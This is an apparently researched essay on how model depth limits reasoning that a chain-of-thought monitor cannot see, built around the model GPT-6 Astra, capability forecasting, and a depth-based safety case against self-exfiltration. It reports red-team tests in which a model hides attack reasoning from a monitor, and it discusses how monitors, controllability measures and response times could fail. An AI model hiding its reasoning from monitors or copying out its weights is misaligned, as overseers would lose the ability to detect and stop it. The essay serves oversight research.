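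A model can also succeed on tasks longer than its 50% horizon. The curve fitted with the ten imaginary benchmarks has a horizon of 18.7 minutes, but it still implies a 10% chance of success on a task of about 16 hours. That estimate shouldn't be taken literally, but a safety case would have to rule out occasional successes as well as typical ones.

The UK AI Security Institute made its own estimate of Astra's horizon before the model's release, using only mathematics competition problems. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the estimate as 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol, the preceding flagship. This fits the competition mathematics benchmark in the other suite, where Astra's median horizon was 24 minutes. The institute had little time to test Astra and warns that the model may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its horizon.

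### Uneven gains

A single horizon hides large differences between tasks:

| Benchmark | What the model has to do | GPT-5.5 | Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| n-hop lookup | Follow a chain of up to ten lookups | 63% | 100% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | Infer a rule from example grids | 28% | 92% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | The same, with harder puzzles | 1% | 55% |
| Chess puzzles | Find the right move | 34% | 78% |
| Competition mathematics | Solve short problems | 39% | 77% |
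| KenKen | Fill a grid using arithmetic clues | 3% | 15% |
| Sudoku | Fill a grid without repeating a number | 25% | 31% |

The testers conclude that Astra is clearly better at tasks that need serial reasoning, including all the puzzles. But its gains on sudoku, KenKen and crosswords were smaller than its average gain. Grid puzzles often require trying a number, finding a contradiction and going back, and Astra may still need written text for that kind of search. Its improvement would probably be more even if it simply had more serial steps available for every task.

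The perfect score on n-hop lookup is less informative about depth than it looks. If the task works like the *k*-hop task of Sanford and colleagues, a five-layer transformer with ideal weights can follow ten hops. GPT-5.5 almost certainly has many more than five layers, so its failures probably came from how it used them.

Published benchmarks can also leak into training data. Subramani suspected at first that this explained Astra's results, and so wrote 24 prompts, most of them questions that chain several facts together. He ran each at least 20 times on Astra and on Sol. One group of questions asks for the chemical element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. The inventor is the one who gave his name to a certain capital city's airport, and the versions differ in how they identify the city:

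| How the question identifies the city | Astra | Sol |
|---|---|---|
| By name, as Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| As the farthest-downstream capital on the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| As the farthest-downstream capital on the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with Ulm described as Albert Einstein's birth city | 20% | 0% |

Astra's accuracy falls as the chain of facts gets longer, which is consistent with each added fact using up serial steps or adding a chance of error. Subramani puts Astra's limit at roughly four or five hops when some of the facts are rare, and Sol's at two or three. The samples are small, and Astra may sometimes guess the answer without completing every step. But Subramani had just written the questions, so memorised answers are unlikely to explain the difference between the two models.

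These results also show that the time a task takes people is a poor measure of the serial steps it requires. Subramani thinks a person who knew the facts could answer any of these questions in under two minutes, yet Astra often fails on them, even though it solves mathematics problems that take people half an hour. A mathematician may spend most of that half hour trying approaches that fail, and a model that immediately recognises the right one might need only a few steps. An evaluator therefore can't convert a 30-minute time horizon into a number of layers.

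Random arithmetic makes it easier to count the steps. In an informal test from September 2026, models had to read a long series of assignments such as "b = b − d" and immediately give the final value of one variable. Astra could handle about four times as many steps as Sol and seven times as many as GPT-4. Some of this lead came from statistical shortcuts that sometimes let Astra predict the result without calculating every step. When the operations blocked the most obvious shortcuts, Astra still handled about three times as many steps as the other models.

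### Filler tokens

The same testers checked whether filler tokens help Astra, by adding the numbers from 1 up to some limit after each question. On competition mathematics, this raised its accuracy considerably:

| Filler tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 77.1% |
| 10 | 79.2% |
| 100 | 86.6% |
| 500 | 89.5% |
| 1,000 | 88.7% |

Filler tokens raised the score on a hashing task from about 20% to 25%. They made no difference to n-hop lookup, where Astra's score was already perfect. On numerical-answer questions about strategic scheming, ten filler tokens lowered accuracy by 14 points, which suggests that they can also distract the model.

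The horizons above come from tests without filler, so they probably understate what Astra can do in mathematics. If Astra is an ordinary transformer, filler adds parallel computation but no depth, so the gain from filler would mean that too little parallel computation was limiting Astra on some problems. But if Astra is looped and its loops share a cache, filler tokens could also lengthen the serial chain. The scores alone aren't enough to tell which is true.

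### Agents that skip the chain of thought

A deployed agent rarely has to finish a task in a single answer. It can issue a command, read the result and issue another, so its computation can continue through many forward passes even if it never writes down any reasoning.

OpenAI describes a test in which researchers instructed Astra to attack a decoy storage system. When they also told it that a monitor was reading its chain of thought, some successful attacks contained only tool calls and no chain of thought. A monitor with access to the tool calls caught every attack. A no-CoT horizon measured on single answers would not have predicted how far an agent could get by making tool calls without a chain of thought.

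In another OpenAI test, Astra had to solve a mathematics problem secretly while working on a software task. It never did so without a monitor detecting it. The researchers had chosen problems for which Astra writes between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens, so the result shows that Astra still cannot do some tasks without visible work, but not how difficult a task must be before Astra needs that work.

### What is known about Astra's depth

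Just before Astra's release, the technology news site The Information reported that the model is a looped transformer. According to *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, The Information's article compared Astra to the looped design of Geiping and colleagues and said that OpenAI was limiting its use of the technique to keep the chain of thought legible. A few hours later, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, responded that the depth of the computation graph in its frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4".

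This statement doesn't establish how deep Sol and Astra are, because OpenAI has never published the depth of GPT-4. A factor of two can also go in either direction, so the statement would still be true if Sol had half of GPT-4's depth and Astra had twice as much, making Astra four times as deep as Sol. Pachocki also didn't say whether he meant the depth for one token or for a whole output, which matters if loops share a cache.

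Greenblatt also raised the concern that the number of loops might be adjustable. Astra could run with few loops now and many more later, perhaps after a little fine-tuning. The essay's estimate of three or four loops for Astra is a guess based on Pachocki's statement, not on any disclosure.

### Explaining the jump

More depth could explain much of the increase in no-CoT horizon from Sol's 3.6 minutes to Astra's 30.9. The essay cites experiments on open-weight models in which the horizon doubled when the number of layers rose by a factor of 1.3. At that rate, the increase would take about 2.3 times as many layers, which is consistent with Pachocki's statement. According to the essay, however, these experiments had several confounders, and repeated layers would probably help less than new ones.

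Subramani suspects the opposite, that looping is especially good for hidden reasoning. A looped model can retrieve facts from its early layers again on a later pass, so it can combine two facts even if the layers storing them are in the wrong order for a single pass. Looping could therefore add usable steps even if Astra's total depth were the same as Sol's. This mechanism is plausible and fits the gains on questions with many hops, but nobody has tested it on Astra.

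Raschka considers looping a minor change. He argues that extra passes move some computation out of the text, but that making a model larger has the same effect. A larger model would also store more facts and do more computation in parallel. OpenAI has not disclosed Astra's width or number of parameters, so outsiders can't estimate how much of the improvement came from size.

Training could have changed how Astra uses its layers, as depth growing did for Kapl and colleagues' models. OpenAI reportedly attributes Astra's result to greater general intelligence rather than recurrence. Subramani objects that this doesn't explain the result, because some specific mechanism has to carry out the additional steps. The two accounts are compatible, since a model may acquire such a mechanism through better training. Training on puzzles like those in the tests would also produce large gains on some benchmarks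 and small ones on others.

Elicitation probably explains only a small part of the difference. The testers used a new prompt for Astra, which they say helped, and took one sample per question instead of the eight they took for GPT-5.5. But Subramani gave Astra and Sol identical prompts and still found a large difference.

These explanations can all be partly true, and each predicts higher scores. Outsiders see only the answers and a reported count of reasoning tokens. Separating the effect of depth from the rest would require OpenAI to publish the layer and loop counts of both models, or to let testers run Astra with different numbers of loops.

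### Erasing the chain in open-weight models

Researchers can test open-weight models differently, by letting the model reason, replacing its chain of thought and then making it answer. In one such test, He and colleagues gave Alibaba's Qwen3 models the A5 word problem, described as a series of rotations of an object. The prompt included the result of every rotation from every position, so the models only had to look up one step after another.

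With its full chain of thought, Qwen3-32B solved 62% of sequences with four moves and 29% of those with eight. With filler in place of the chain, or with no chain, no model scored above 3% at any length.

He and colleagues take this as agreement with their theory, which caps accuracy on long sequences at 1 in 60. But four moves is a short sequence, and the two-layer transformers they trained on the task could track about eight. The Qwen models also scored no better on addition modulo 60, which shallow circuits can solve at any length. The Qwen models' failure therefore reflects what they had learned to do without a chain of thought, and is little evidence of the limits of their depth.

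The team also tested Qwen3-32B and three smaller DeepSeek models on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, and on two years of the AIME, an American mathematics competition. Replacing the chain with filler lowered accuracy on MATH-500 by 52 to 60 percentage points. Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell by 82 points on the 2024 AIME and 69 on the 2025 AIME. Several other replacements that did not depend on the chain's content gave similar results, differing by at most 11 points.

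On the 2024 AIME, Qwen3-32B's final pass seems mostly to read out a result that the chain of thought has already reached. When He and colleagues kept only the first half of each chain, the model got 33% of the problems right, and the answer already appeared in 38% of the shortened chains. Shuffling the sentences changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points, because the model could still find the sentence with the answer. Shuffling the tokens lowered accuracy as much as erasing the chain.

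These results don't establish the ceiling on MATH-500 or the AIME, meaning the best accuracy any shallow circuit of a given size could reach. After the erasure, the models still solved between 13% and 33% of MATH-500, with the largest model doing best. Each score is only a lower bound on the ceiling, since other weights might do better and a large enough circuit could store all 500 answers.

The models had also learned to reason at length before answering, so filler in place of that reasoning is unfamiliar input. Training them to answer immediately might recover some of the lost accuracy. All four models lost a similar share of MATH-500, which leads He and colleagues to suggest that the number of problems that need a chain of thought doesn't fall as models get larger. But their largest model has 32 billion parameters, and Astra solved 77% of another set of competition problems without a chain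 of thought. Whether a problem needs written reasoning depends on the model as well as the problem, and the 82-point drop on the AIME applies to Qwen3-32B as its developers trained it.

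## Depth as a predictor in capability forecasts

A forecaster would want warning of a jump like the one from Sol to Astra. Depth looks like a good basis for that warning because developers choose it before training. By contrast, Sheffield and colleagues point out that nobody can know for sure before training what a model will be able to do without written reasoning.

### From layers to tasks

A forecast based on depth needs a trend that predicts how deep future models will be, a way to convert depth into usable serial steps, and an estimate of how many steps each task takes.

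The trend in depth has the best support. The depth of open-weight models has risen slowly with their size, which suggests growth of about 22% per year. At that rate, the successor to an 80-layer model three years later would have about 145 layers. But new architectures can break the trend. Sheffield and colleagues note that Kimi-K3, a recent open model, is deeper than an ordinary transformer of its size because of its recurrent layers.

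It is much harder to estimate how many serial steps those 65 extra layers would add. In Merrill and Sabharwal's experiments with the shell game, every 4.8 extra layers doubled the number of moves a model could follow, so 65 would multiply it by more than 10,000. But Liu and colleagues' measurements of Pythia models suggest that extra layers mostly join existing groups and average out their errors. If so, 65 more might add no serial steps. Which result is the better guide depends on what the future model's training rewards.

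The third part, the number of steps per task, is missing for everything except synthetic problems.

### The record so far

Depth in open-weight models doubles every three to four years, but Greenblatt estimates that no-CoT horizons in mathematics double every nine months. At those rates, the horizon would double four or five times while depth doubles once.

Depth could still explain part of this growth. In the experiments on open-weight models cited in the essay on Astra's architecture, the horizon doubled with each 1.3-fold increase in the number of layers. If depth grows by 22% per year, that alone would double the horizon about every 16 months, a little over half the observed rate. The true share is probably smaller, because deeper models also tend to be larger and better trained.

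*Think Fast*, the forecast with the clearest record, extrapolated from measured no-CoT ability between 2019 and April 2026 and didn't use depth. According to *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, the median prediction in *Think Fast* was that time horizons could exceed 7 minutes by 2028, and it expected about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. In September 2026, the same testers put Astra's horizon between 8 minutes and 1 hour, probably between 15 and 40 minutes. If the narrower range is right, Astra passed 7 minutes more than a year early and may have reached 30 minutes more than three years early.

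The forecast was probably too slow, but nobody can say by how much until there are tests with longer tasks. The low end of the range is only a minute above the 2028 prediction. The median of Astra's horizons on individual benchmarks shows no growth over GPT-5.5, but it leaves out the benchmarks Astra has nearly solved, including several where it improved most.

This miss counts against extrapolating from past ability, but the depth trend would have done no better, since it implies only about 9% more depth in five months. Knowing Astra's own depth might have helped, but Sheffield and colleagues guessed at it only after the model's release. They think Astra could be two or three times as deep as OpenAI's best earlier models, which would be roughly enough to explain the jump if every 1.3-fold increase in layers doubles the horizon.

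### Jumps without new layers

A model can go from usually failing a task to usually succeeding with no change in depth. Suppose a task has 20 steps, the model has to get every one right, and its errors are independent. If it gets each step right with probability *p*, it completes the task with probability *p*²⁰. Raising *p* from 0.90 to 0.99 increases the success rate from 12% to 82%.

| Reliability per step | Success on 20 steps | Success on 100 steps | Steps completed half the time |
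|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 12% | 0.003% | 7 |
| 0.95 | 36% | 0.6% | 14 |
| 0.99 | 82% | 37% | 69 |
| 0.999 | 98% | 90% | 693 |

The last column works like a time horizon, which gets about ten times longer with each tenfold cut in the error rate. Better data or longer training could produce that cut without adding layers. Horizons can therefore grow quickly while depth barely changes, as long as the model already has enough layers for the steps.

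Extra layers can have the same effect without adding serial steps. If they average out errors, and the error per step falls in inverse proportion to depth, doubling the layers would raise reliability per step from 90% to 95% and success on a 20-step task from 12% to 36%. An evaluator who saw this improvement might wrongly conclude that the task needs the greater depth. These figures are only illustrative, because Liu and colleagues measured the average error in predicting text, not the error per step.

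Real tasks can often be completed despite a mistake. The model may correct it, or it may stop mattering, as when a wall resets the position in the corridor task. Errors also tend to cluster on hard problems, so overall success rises more gradually than the formula implies.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers have argued about such jumps since 2022, when Wei and colleagues published *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if models given a few examples in the prompt perform at chance up to a certain scale and then do much better (*Agentic Large Language Models*, 2026), and they listed 137 such abilities (*Emergence*, 2025). Scale meant training compute, parameters or data. Larger models are usually both deeper and wider, so these results don't show whether depth caused any of the jumps.

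In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that most of the jumps came from the choice of metric. The score on a test that accepts only fully correct answers behaves like *p*²⁰. When they scored the same kind of output with continuous measures, such as the probability a model gives to the right answer, most of the curves became smooth. Pass marks have a similar effect. In an example from *From Approximation to Emergence*, a model's underlying score rises steadily with the logarithm of its size, but the test result jumps from 0 to 1 when the score crosses the pass mark.

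This argument is convincing for many published graphs, but it offers limited reassurance about safety. If a cyberattack works only when every step succeeds, the harm itself is all-or-nothing. A smooth underlying measure helps a forecaster only if someone identifies it and tracks it before the attack starts to work.

Some later evidence favours real thresholds. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) describes work by Du and colleagues, who compared models by loss (their average error in predicting the next token) instead of by size. Some abilities appeared only once the loss fell below a tipping point, which remained when they used continuous metrics. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes in several continuous measures at once, including word length and vocabulary. These changes are evidence of a real reorganisation inside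 small models, although such measures are only distantly related to dangerous abilities. Lu and colleagues instead attribute the supposedly emergent abilities to a combination of memory, linguistic knowledge and learning from examples in the prompt.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states that researchers still disagree about how unpredictable sudden jumps in capability are and cannot yet tell whether new methods will make them easier to forecast. In one of its examples, models suddenly became much better at adding large numbers when testers prompted them to work step by step. This prompting added no layers to the models.

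Better metrics have not solved the forecasting problem either. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) concludes that predicting performance on particular tasks remains difficult even with carefully constructed metrics. The most optimistic result is from September 2026. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) claims to predict when an ability will appear in individual training runs of small models, and reports passing three blind tests. But it lists several obstacles to using the method on frontier models:

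- The method needs a known early sign of the ability. Induction heads, which perform a single hop of the *k*-hop task, have one. Most abilities of concern do not.
- The forecaster also needs runs in which the ability cannot appear, to check for false alarms. Frontier developers usually train each model only once.
- A change in the training recipe can shift the time at which the ability appears, which ruins a fixed calibration.

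The paper suggests creating the missing runs by removing the training signal required for the ability or by using an architecture that cannot support it. A proven limit on depth could help, since a network with too few layers would be a reliable negative example.

### Depth against width

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) found that a model's loss depends strongly on the number of parameters and only weakly on how a developer divides them between depth and width. A transformer with *L* layers and vectors of length *d* has about 12*Ld*² parameters outside its token embeddings, so a shallower model can have as many parameters as a deeper one if its vectors are longer. The paper's model with 6 layers and vectors of length 4,288 came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 layers and vectors of length 1,600. Forecasters therefore can't reliably infer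 a model's depth from the most efficient use of a training budget.

A 3% difference in loss isn't trivial, since by their formula a model needs about 1.5 times as many parameters to lower its loss that much. But having eight times as many layers makes a far larger difference to the number of potential serial steps, and the loss barely reflects it. Scores on particular tasks may reflect it better. *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (2022) reports that Tay and colleagues found depth had an unusually strong effect on performance after fine-tuning.

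More recent studies disagree about the best ratio of depth to width. Liu and colleagues split the loss into separate terms for depth and width, each roughly inversely proportional to its variable. Since the number of parameters grows like width squared times depth, minimizing loss for a given number of parameters then means scaling width and depth in proportion. Doubling both takes eight times as many parameters. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that real models don't follow this rule exactly. *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression* (2025) describes a fixed ratio of depth to width as common practice but notes that existing theory couldn't justify it as the best use of compute. *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws* (2026) cites work by Petty and colleagues in which adding layers at a fixed number of parameters brought diminishing returns, even on tests of combining familiar parts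 in new ways.

Fahim and Karim (2026) argue in *The Depth Delusion* that too many layers make a model worse. In their largest comparison, a 64-layer model had a loss about 5% higher than a 32-layer model of similar size. They propose a critical depth of about 2.43 times the natural logarithm of the width, which implies that Llama 3 70B should have about 22 layers instead of 80.

Their own results contradict that formula. It gives a critical depth of 19 layers for their best 3-billion-parameter model, but the model has 40. They also ran each configuration only once, with the same peak learning rate for every shape. *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws* notes that adjusting training to depth can make deep models more efficient, so their deepest models may have had unsuitable settings. In *Gemstones*, McLeish and colleagues (2025) trained models of many shapes with up to 2 billion parameters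 and found that scaling-law recommendations depend heavily on such experimental details.

Even so, these rules imply similar growth in depth. The table assumes that training compute grows fivefold per year. For Liu and colleagues' rule, it also assumes that parameters grow with the square root of compute.

| Basis | Growth in depth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Fahim and Karim's optimum | 21% | 3.6 years |
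| Trend in open-weight models | 22% | 3.4 years |
| Width and depth in proportion | 31% | 2.6 years |

The trend is therefore plausible as long as developers keep scaling ordinary transformers in the usual way. But because loss is so insensitive to shape, a developer could double the depth of a single model at the same number of parameters, and loss might increase only slightly. Outsiders could not detect the change from the model's size or training compute.

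Why loss is inversely related to depth also matters to a forecaster. *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied a simplified transformer that has to average the labels of the two most relevant examples in its prompt. Its loss with *L* layers is *C* + (*A* − *C*)/*L*, where *A* is the average error of a single layer's prediction and *C* is the part of the error that the layers share. In this model, *A* and *C* settle to constants as *L* grows, so adding layers removes the differences between the layers' errors but not the shared part. When the task was to copy the label of a single matching example, layers beyond the first brought no benefit.

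These results show that the gains from added depth can depend on the task and can stop at a floor. But in the main experiments every layer receives the same examples, unchanged, so the layers work in parallel by design. Peng and colleagues saw similar signs of averaging when they relaxed this and other simplifications, but their tasks still don't test how far a language model can build each step on the last.

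### What forecasters use instead

Most current forecasts start from measured ability. Some extrapolate time horizons, while others use benchmark scores or indices that combine many benchmarks into one number. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions extrapolations of this kind that suggest research-level performance in specialised scientific fields within a few years. Other methods predict scores from parameter count and the amounts of data and compute, or from the loss.

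Measures of ability include gains from every source, such as more layers, better data or a new training method. They also don't require forecasters to convert layers to steps or steps to tasks. But forecasters can measure only models that already exist, and strong models can become too capable for the tests to measure, as Astra did. A trend in ability can also stop holding when developers change the architecture.

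Depth could serve as a warning of such a change. If a developer disclosed before training that its next model would be twice as deep, or would loop its layers, forecasters could allow for a faster rise in no-CoT ability and prepare longer tests. They still couldn't calculate which tasks the model would learn or when. A plan to keep the depth unchanged would give them little reason to expect slow progress, because fewer errors per step can make a model's horizon many times longer without adding layers.

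## Depth bounds in a safety case

Even if depth is a poor guide to what a model will learn next, it may still help a developer oversee the model it already has. If a harmful plan is too long for one forward pass, the model has to write part of it down, where someone can read it. A developer who makes this argument accepts that the model may be dangerous and tries to show only that it can't do serious harm without leaving a readable trace.

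Korbak and colleagues distinguish two reasons why a chain of thought may reveal what a model is doing. The model may be unable to complete the task without writing out its reasoning, or it may tend to write it out even when it doesn't need to. Depth is relevant only to the first reason, which is also the more useful one in a safety case because further training can change a tendency. Korbak and colleagues believed in 2025 that current models had what they call the externalised reasoning property: for difficult enough tasks, a transformer must use its chain of thought as working memory, and by default people can understand what it writes there.

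Schulz turns this into a safety case with two parts. The developer first shows that the model lacks dangerous capabilities without its chain of thought, and then that a monitor would detect any dangerous capability that the chain adds. The second part relies on a 2025 finding by Emmons and colleagues that the chain faithfully reflected a model's steps when the model needed it to reach an answer, but could be a justification made up afterwards when the model didn't need it. The chain doesn't have to be a complete record. A model may write irrelevant things or do harmless reasoning in its vectors, as long as it can't work out the dangerous part there.

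### One model and one hazard

Suppose a developer wants to use the 80-layer model from the earlier depth count as a coding agent inside its own network. The agent writes a chain of thought, runs commands and keeps notes in text. The hazard, which is also Schulz's example, is self-exfiltration, in which the model copies its own weights to a computer outside the developer's control. The developer's later safeguards can't affect a stolen copy, so it makes sense to treat the theft itself as the event to prevent, even though it isn't yet "severe harm" as OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines it (thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage).

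The argument then has five premises:

1. Every way of copying the weights out unnoticed requires more than 6,880 levels of computation in sequence.
2. Between one readable token and the next, the model can carry out at most 6,880 levels.
3. The text that the model has to write includes enough of the plan to give it away.
4. The text means what it appears to mean.
5. A monitor reads all of it, and someone stops the model before the copy is complete.

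### How long a theft has to be

Premise 1 rests on expert judgement. Korbak and colleagues name self-exfiltration as a harm that probably requires difficult reasoning. Schulz also thinks a model probably could not escape from a server in a single forward pass. Both judgements are plausible, but neither is quantified. Nobody has shown that the shortest method of self-exfiltration takes more than 6,880 levels, or even more than 100. The doubling constructions make this harder to show, because a few dozen layers can sometimes replace thousands of steps that a person would take one by one.

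The number of steps also depends on where the model works. If the agent has no access to the weights and no route out of the network, it would probably need a long plan. If its normal duties include moving model files between servers, one wrong command might be enough. Korbak and colleagues expect the number of dangerous actions that need little reasoning to grow as people trust AI systems with more high-stakes tasks. A developer could defend premise 1 by restricting the agent's permissions, but then the safety case would rely mostly on those restrictions and very little on depth.

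Schulz relies on testing instead of counting serial steps. The evaluator runs the usual tests for dangerous capabilities with the chain of thought blocked and records the best performance the model can reach. This has to include trying filler tokens, which can raise a model's score considerably, and training the model. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) gives significant fine-tuning on similar tasks as an example of good elicitation. If the model still fails, that is much better evidence than a guess about serial steps, but it covers only the tasks and weights tested.

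"Without a chain of thought" has no obvious meaning for an agent, because commands and their results are also text that the model reads back. An agent that can run commands can use them as working memory, but if the evaluator blocks them, the agent can't steal anything and the test is trivial. The sensible solution is to treat commands as part of the readable text and make sure the monitor in premise 5 reads them too.

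### Checking the architecture

Premise 2 has the best support of the five. When an ordinary transformer's design is public, anyone can recompute the 6,880 levels. The bound holds for every setting of the weights, so no prompt or fine-tuning can make the model exceed it.

A depth bound fails if the model's real design differs from the description. Running all the layers twice would double the bound, and loops that share a cache would make it grow with every token, including filler tokens. The developer knows whether its model does either, but outsiders often don't. For Astra, outsiders have only press reports and Pachocki's comparison with GPT-4.

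Companies that build products on someone else's model are in a similar position. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, find that these companies would benefit from a safety case for the model, which they could include in their own safety cases. Frontier developers do not currently provide one.

An accurate description of a model's architecture can omit important facts about its training. Sheffield and colleagues warn that a shallow model might acquire skills by distillation, which means training on another model's outputs. If the other model reasons in vectors, the shallow one could inherit abilities that it would never have learned while people were monitoring its own text, and its depth would not change. Sheffield and colleagues suggest that companies disclose whether and how they use very deep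 models in distillation.

### What the text has to contain

Even if premises 1 and 2 hold, they guarantee only that some of the reasoning passes through the text. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that the visible part might look harmless while the incriminating part stays inside the model.

The depth bound gives a minimum amount of text. If a task takes *N* levels in sequence and the model can do at most *D* between tokens, the chain has to pass through at least *N*/*D* − 1 tokens, rounded up. Suppose the theft takes a million levels, an invented figure because nobody knows the real one.

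| Design | Levels between readable points | Tokens the chain must pass through |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary 80-layer transformer | 6,880 | 145 |
| All layers looped twice | 13,760 | 72 |
| All layers looped ten times | 68,800 | 14 |
| Latent reasoning, 1,000 steps | 6.9 million | None |

For the ordinary transformer, the minimum is about 150 tokens, or a hundred words. An agent might write 100,000 tokens during a long job, so the minimum would be about 0.15% of the total. The formula also doesn't determine what those tokens reveal. In practice models write far more than the minimum, which is a large part of why monitoring is useful, but the bound on depth doesn't require this.

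Experiments support premise 3 better than the formula does. Emmons and colleagues found that models struggled to hide their reasoning from a monitor when the task required them to write it out. This is good evidence about 2025 models but weaker evidence about later ones, which Schulz warns may be able to conceal more.

### Whether the words keep their meaning

Language models learn from human text, so the words in their chain of thought tend to have their ordinary meanings. Korbak and colleagues report that models' chains of thought have contained plain statements of misbehaviour, such as "Let's hack".

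Reinforcement learning can make a model's reasoning less legible because it rewards correct answers whether or not people can follow the reasoning. Schulz notes that OpenAI's o3 already used some terms in unusual ways that made its reasoning hard to interpret. Long chains of thought also take more compute, and a model that learns to shorten them may end up with a shorthand that nobody else understands. Some features of training work against this, because developers usually penalise a model for moving too far from its behaviour before reinforcement learning, and the model still has to write final answers that people understand.

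A depth count does not help establish premise 4, because the count for the 80-layer model would still be 6,880 levels if the model's text drifted into gibberish and the premise became false.

Evaluators therefore need other measurements. One is chain-of-thought controllability, which is how often a model can follow instructions about the form of its reasoning, for example to answer a genetics question without using the word "chromosome". A low score is reassuring because it suggests that the model can't easily shape its reasoning for an audience. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports that GPT-5.4 Thinking, the first model for which OpenAI published this score, succeeded only 0.3% of the time on long chains. In the accompanying study, reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers reduced controllability more than tenfold.

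Six months later, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*, Astra followed such instructions nearly four times as often as Sol did on chains of the same length, and OpenAI found Astra harder to monitor. The figures for GPT-5.4 come from longer chains, so they aren't directly comparable. Even so, a developer who had relied on low controllability in March would have needed a new argument for Astra by September. Sheffield and colleagues say the cause is unclear, but that greater depth could be a significant part of it.

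Mistakes in training are another risk. OpenAI found that it had accidentally graded chains of thought during reinforcement learning, which can teach a model to write reasoning that scores well with the grader. *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, written after OpenAI shared an early draft with Redwood Research, welcomes the disclosure. The reviewer is more worried about whether companies will develop practices that reliably catch such errors before they affect several frontier models.

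### Stopping the model in time

Premise 5 concerns how the developer runs its systems. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. For likely violations of critical security boundaries, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

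That may be fast enough for a slow intrusion, but not for the last step of a theft. If the hypothetical model has 70 billion weights of 16 bits each, the file is 140 gigabytes. A 10-gigabit-per-second connection could transfer it in under two minutes. The developer would also have to limit how quickly data can leave the network or stop suspicious activity automatically. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI recommends a system that alerts a person on call and automatically pauses the affected training run.

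The argument fails if any one premise does, so proving premise 2 beyond doubt adds little while premise 1 remains a guess. A premise as uncertain as "probably requires difficult reasoning" falls far short of the confidence needed to show a yearly risk of one in ten million, the target Buhl and colleagues set, so a developer would need other safeguards that still work if this argument is wrong.

### An agent that runs for hours

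A developer can't show that an agent is unable to plan a theft just by pointing out that its model has 80 layers. That may be too few in a single forward pass, but after the agent writes 100,000 tokens, its longest chain of computation can be about 8 million layers. It can then summarise its work in text and continue in a new context, all without raising its opaque serial depth above 6,880.

Tools let the agent do even more. Sheffield and colleagues do not count a computer that the model operates as part of the AI system, so an agent can write a short program and have an ordinary processor run billions of steps in sequence. It can follow the shell game through any number of moves just by writing a loop.

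In 2025, Korbak and colleagues wrote that the systems of the time were unlikely to manage a sophisticated cyberattack even without safeguards. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. That same month, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described an internal model trained for long-running tasks that failed in ways the existing pre-deployment tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from these failures, and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions before restoring limited use. A layer count would have given no warning of these failures, since it does not depend on how long the model runs.

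### What depth can still do

Before training, a developer has no model to test, but it can calculate the depth of each design it is considering and reject those that would allow much longer hidden reasoning. The developer only has to judge that more hidden reasoning makes oversight harder, not know which tasks the extra depth would make possible. Korbak and colleagues suggest that if a company deploys a model with a new architecture and no readable chain of thought, it should explain that decision in the system card, the report published with the model.

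Rejecting designs that feed back vectors instead of tokens may reduce performance. Schulz explains that a vector preserves more information than a token, and that feeding vectors back lets training adjust a whole chain of steps together. In 2025 nobody had shown that such designs scale to the level of the best models. If they do, a company that keeps to readable text could fall behind competitors that adopt them.

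A developer can also use depth to decide when to run more thorough tests. For example, it could repeat its full set of monitorability tests whenever a model is 1.5 times as deep as the last model that went through them. At the recent depth growth rate of 22% per year, ordinary scaling would require a repeat about every two years, while running all the layers twice would require one immediately. The developer would still have to measure no-CoT ability in every new model, because better training can improve it without adding layers.

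Finally, depth helps an evaluator interpret a failed test. Without its chain of thought, Qwen3-32B failed on shell-game sequences short enough for a trained two-layer transformer to solve. Fine-tuning might remove such a failure, so a safety case shouldn't treat it as a lasting limit. Depth can also help explain an unexpected success. If a new version does much better at the same depth, the evaluator can rule out added layers and look for changes in training or width.

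### Proposals for disclosure

Most of these uses require knowing a model's depth, and outsiders usually don't know it. In September 2026, Redwood Research proposed that AI companies regularly report the opaque serial depth of their models, including the highest figure among those in real use and the figures for the most widely used ones. The reports would cover every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier, including research prototypes that never leave the company. Redwood argues that a hard-to-monitor design is easier to abandon while it is still a prototype.

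Third parties would verify the reports, possibly without seeing the architecture, by interviewing employees and giving them a way to report false statements. A company could express its model's depth as a multiple of an open-weight model's. It would have to count both the same way, so that it couldn't make its own model look shallower by changing the method.

Beyond depth, the proposal would have outside experts see the unredacted results of a company's monitorability tests and run their own, perhaps every six months and after any significant increase in depth. Each company would also publish a policy explaining which designs it considers risky, what evidence would show that such a design is still monitorable, and how it weighs performance against monitorability.

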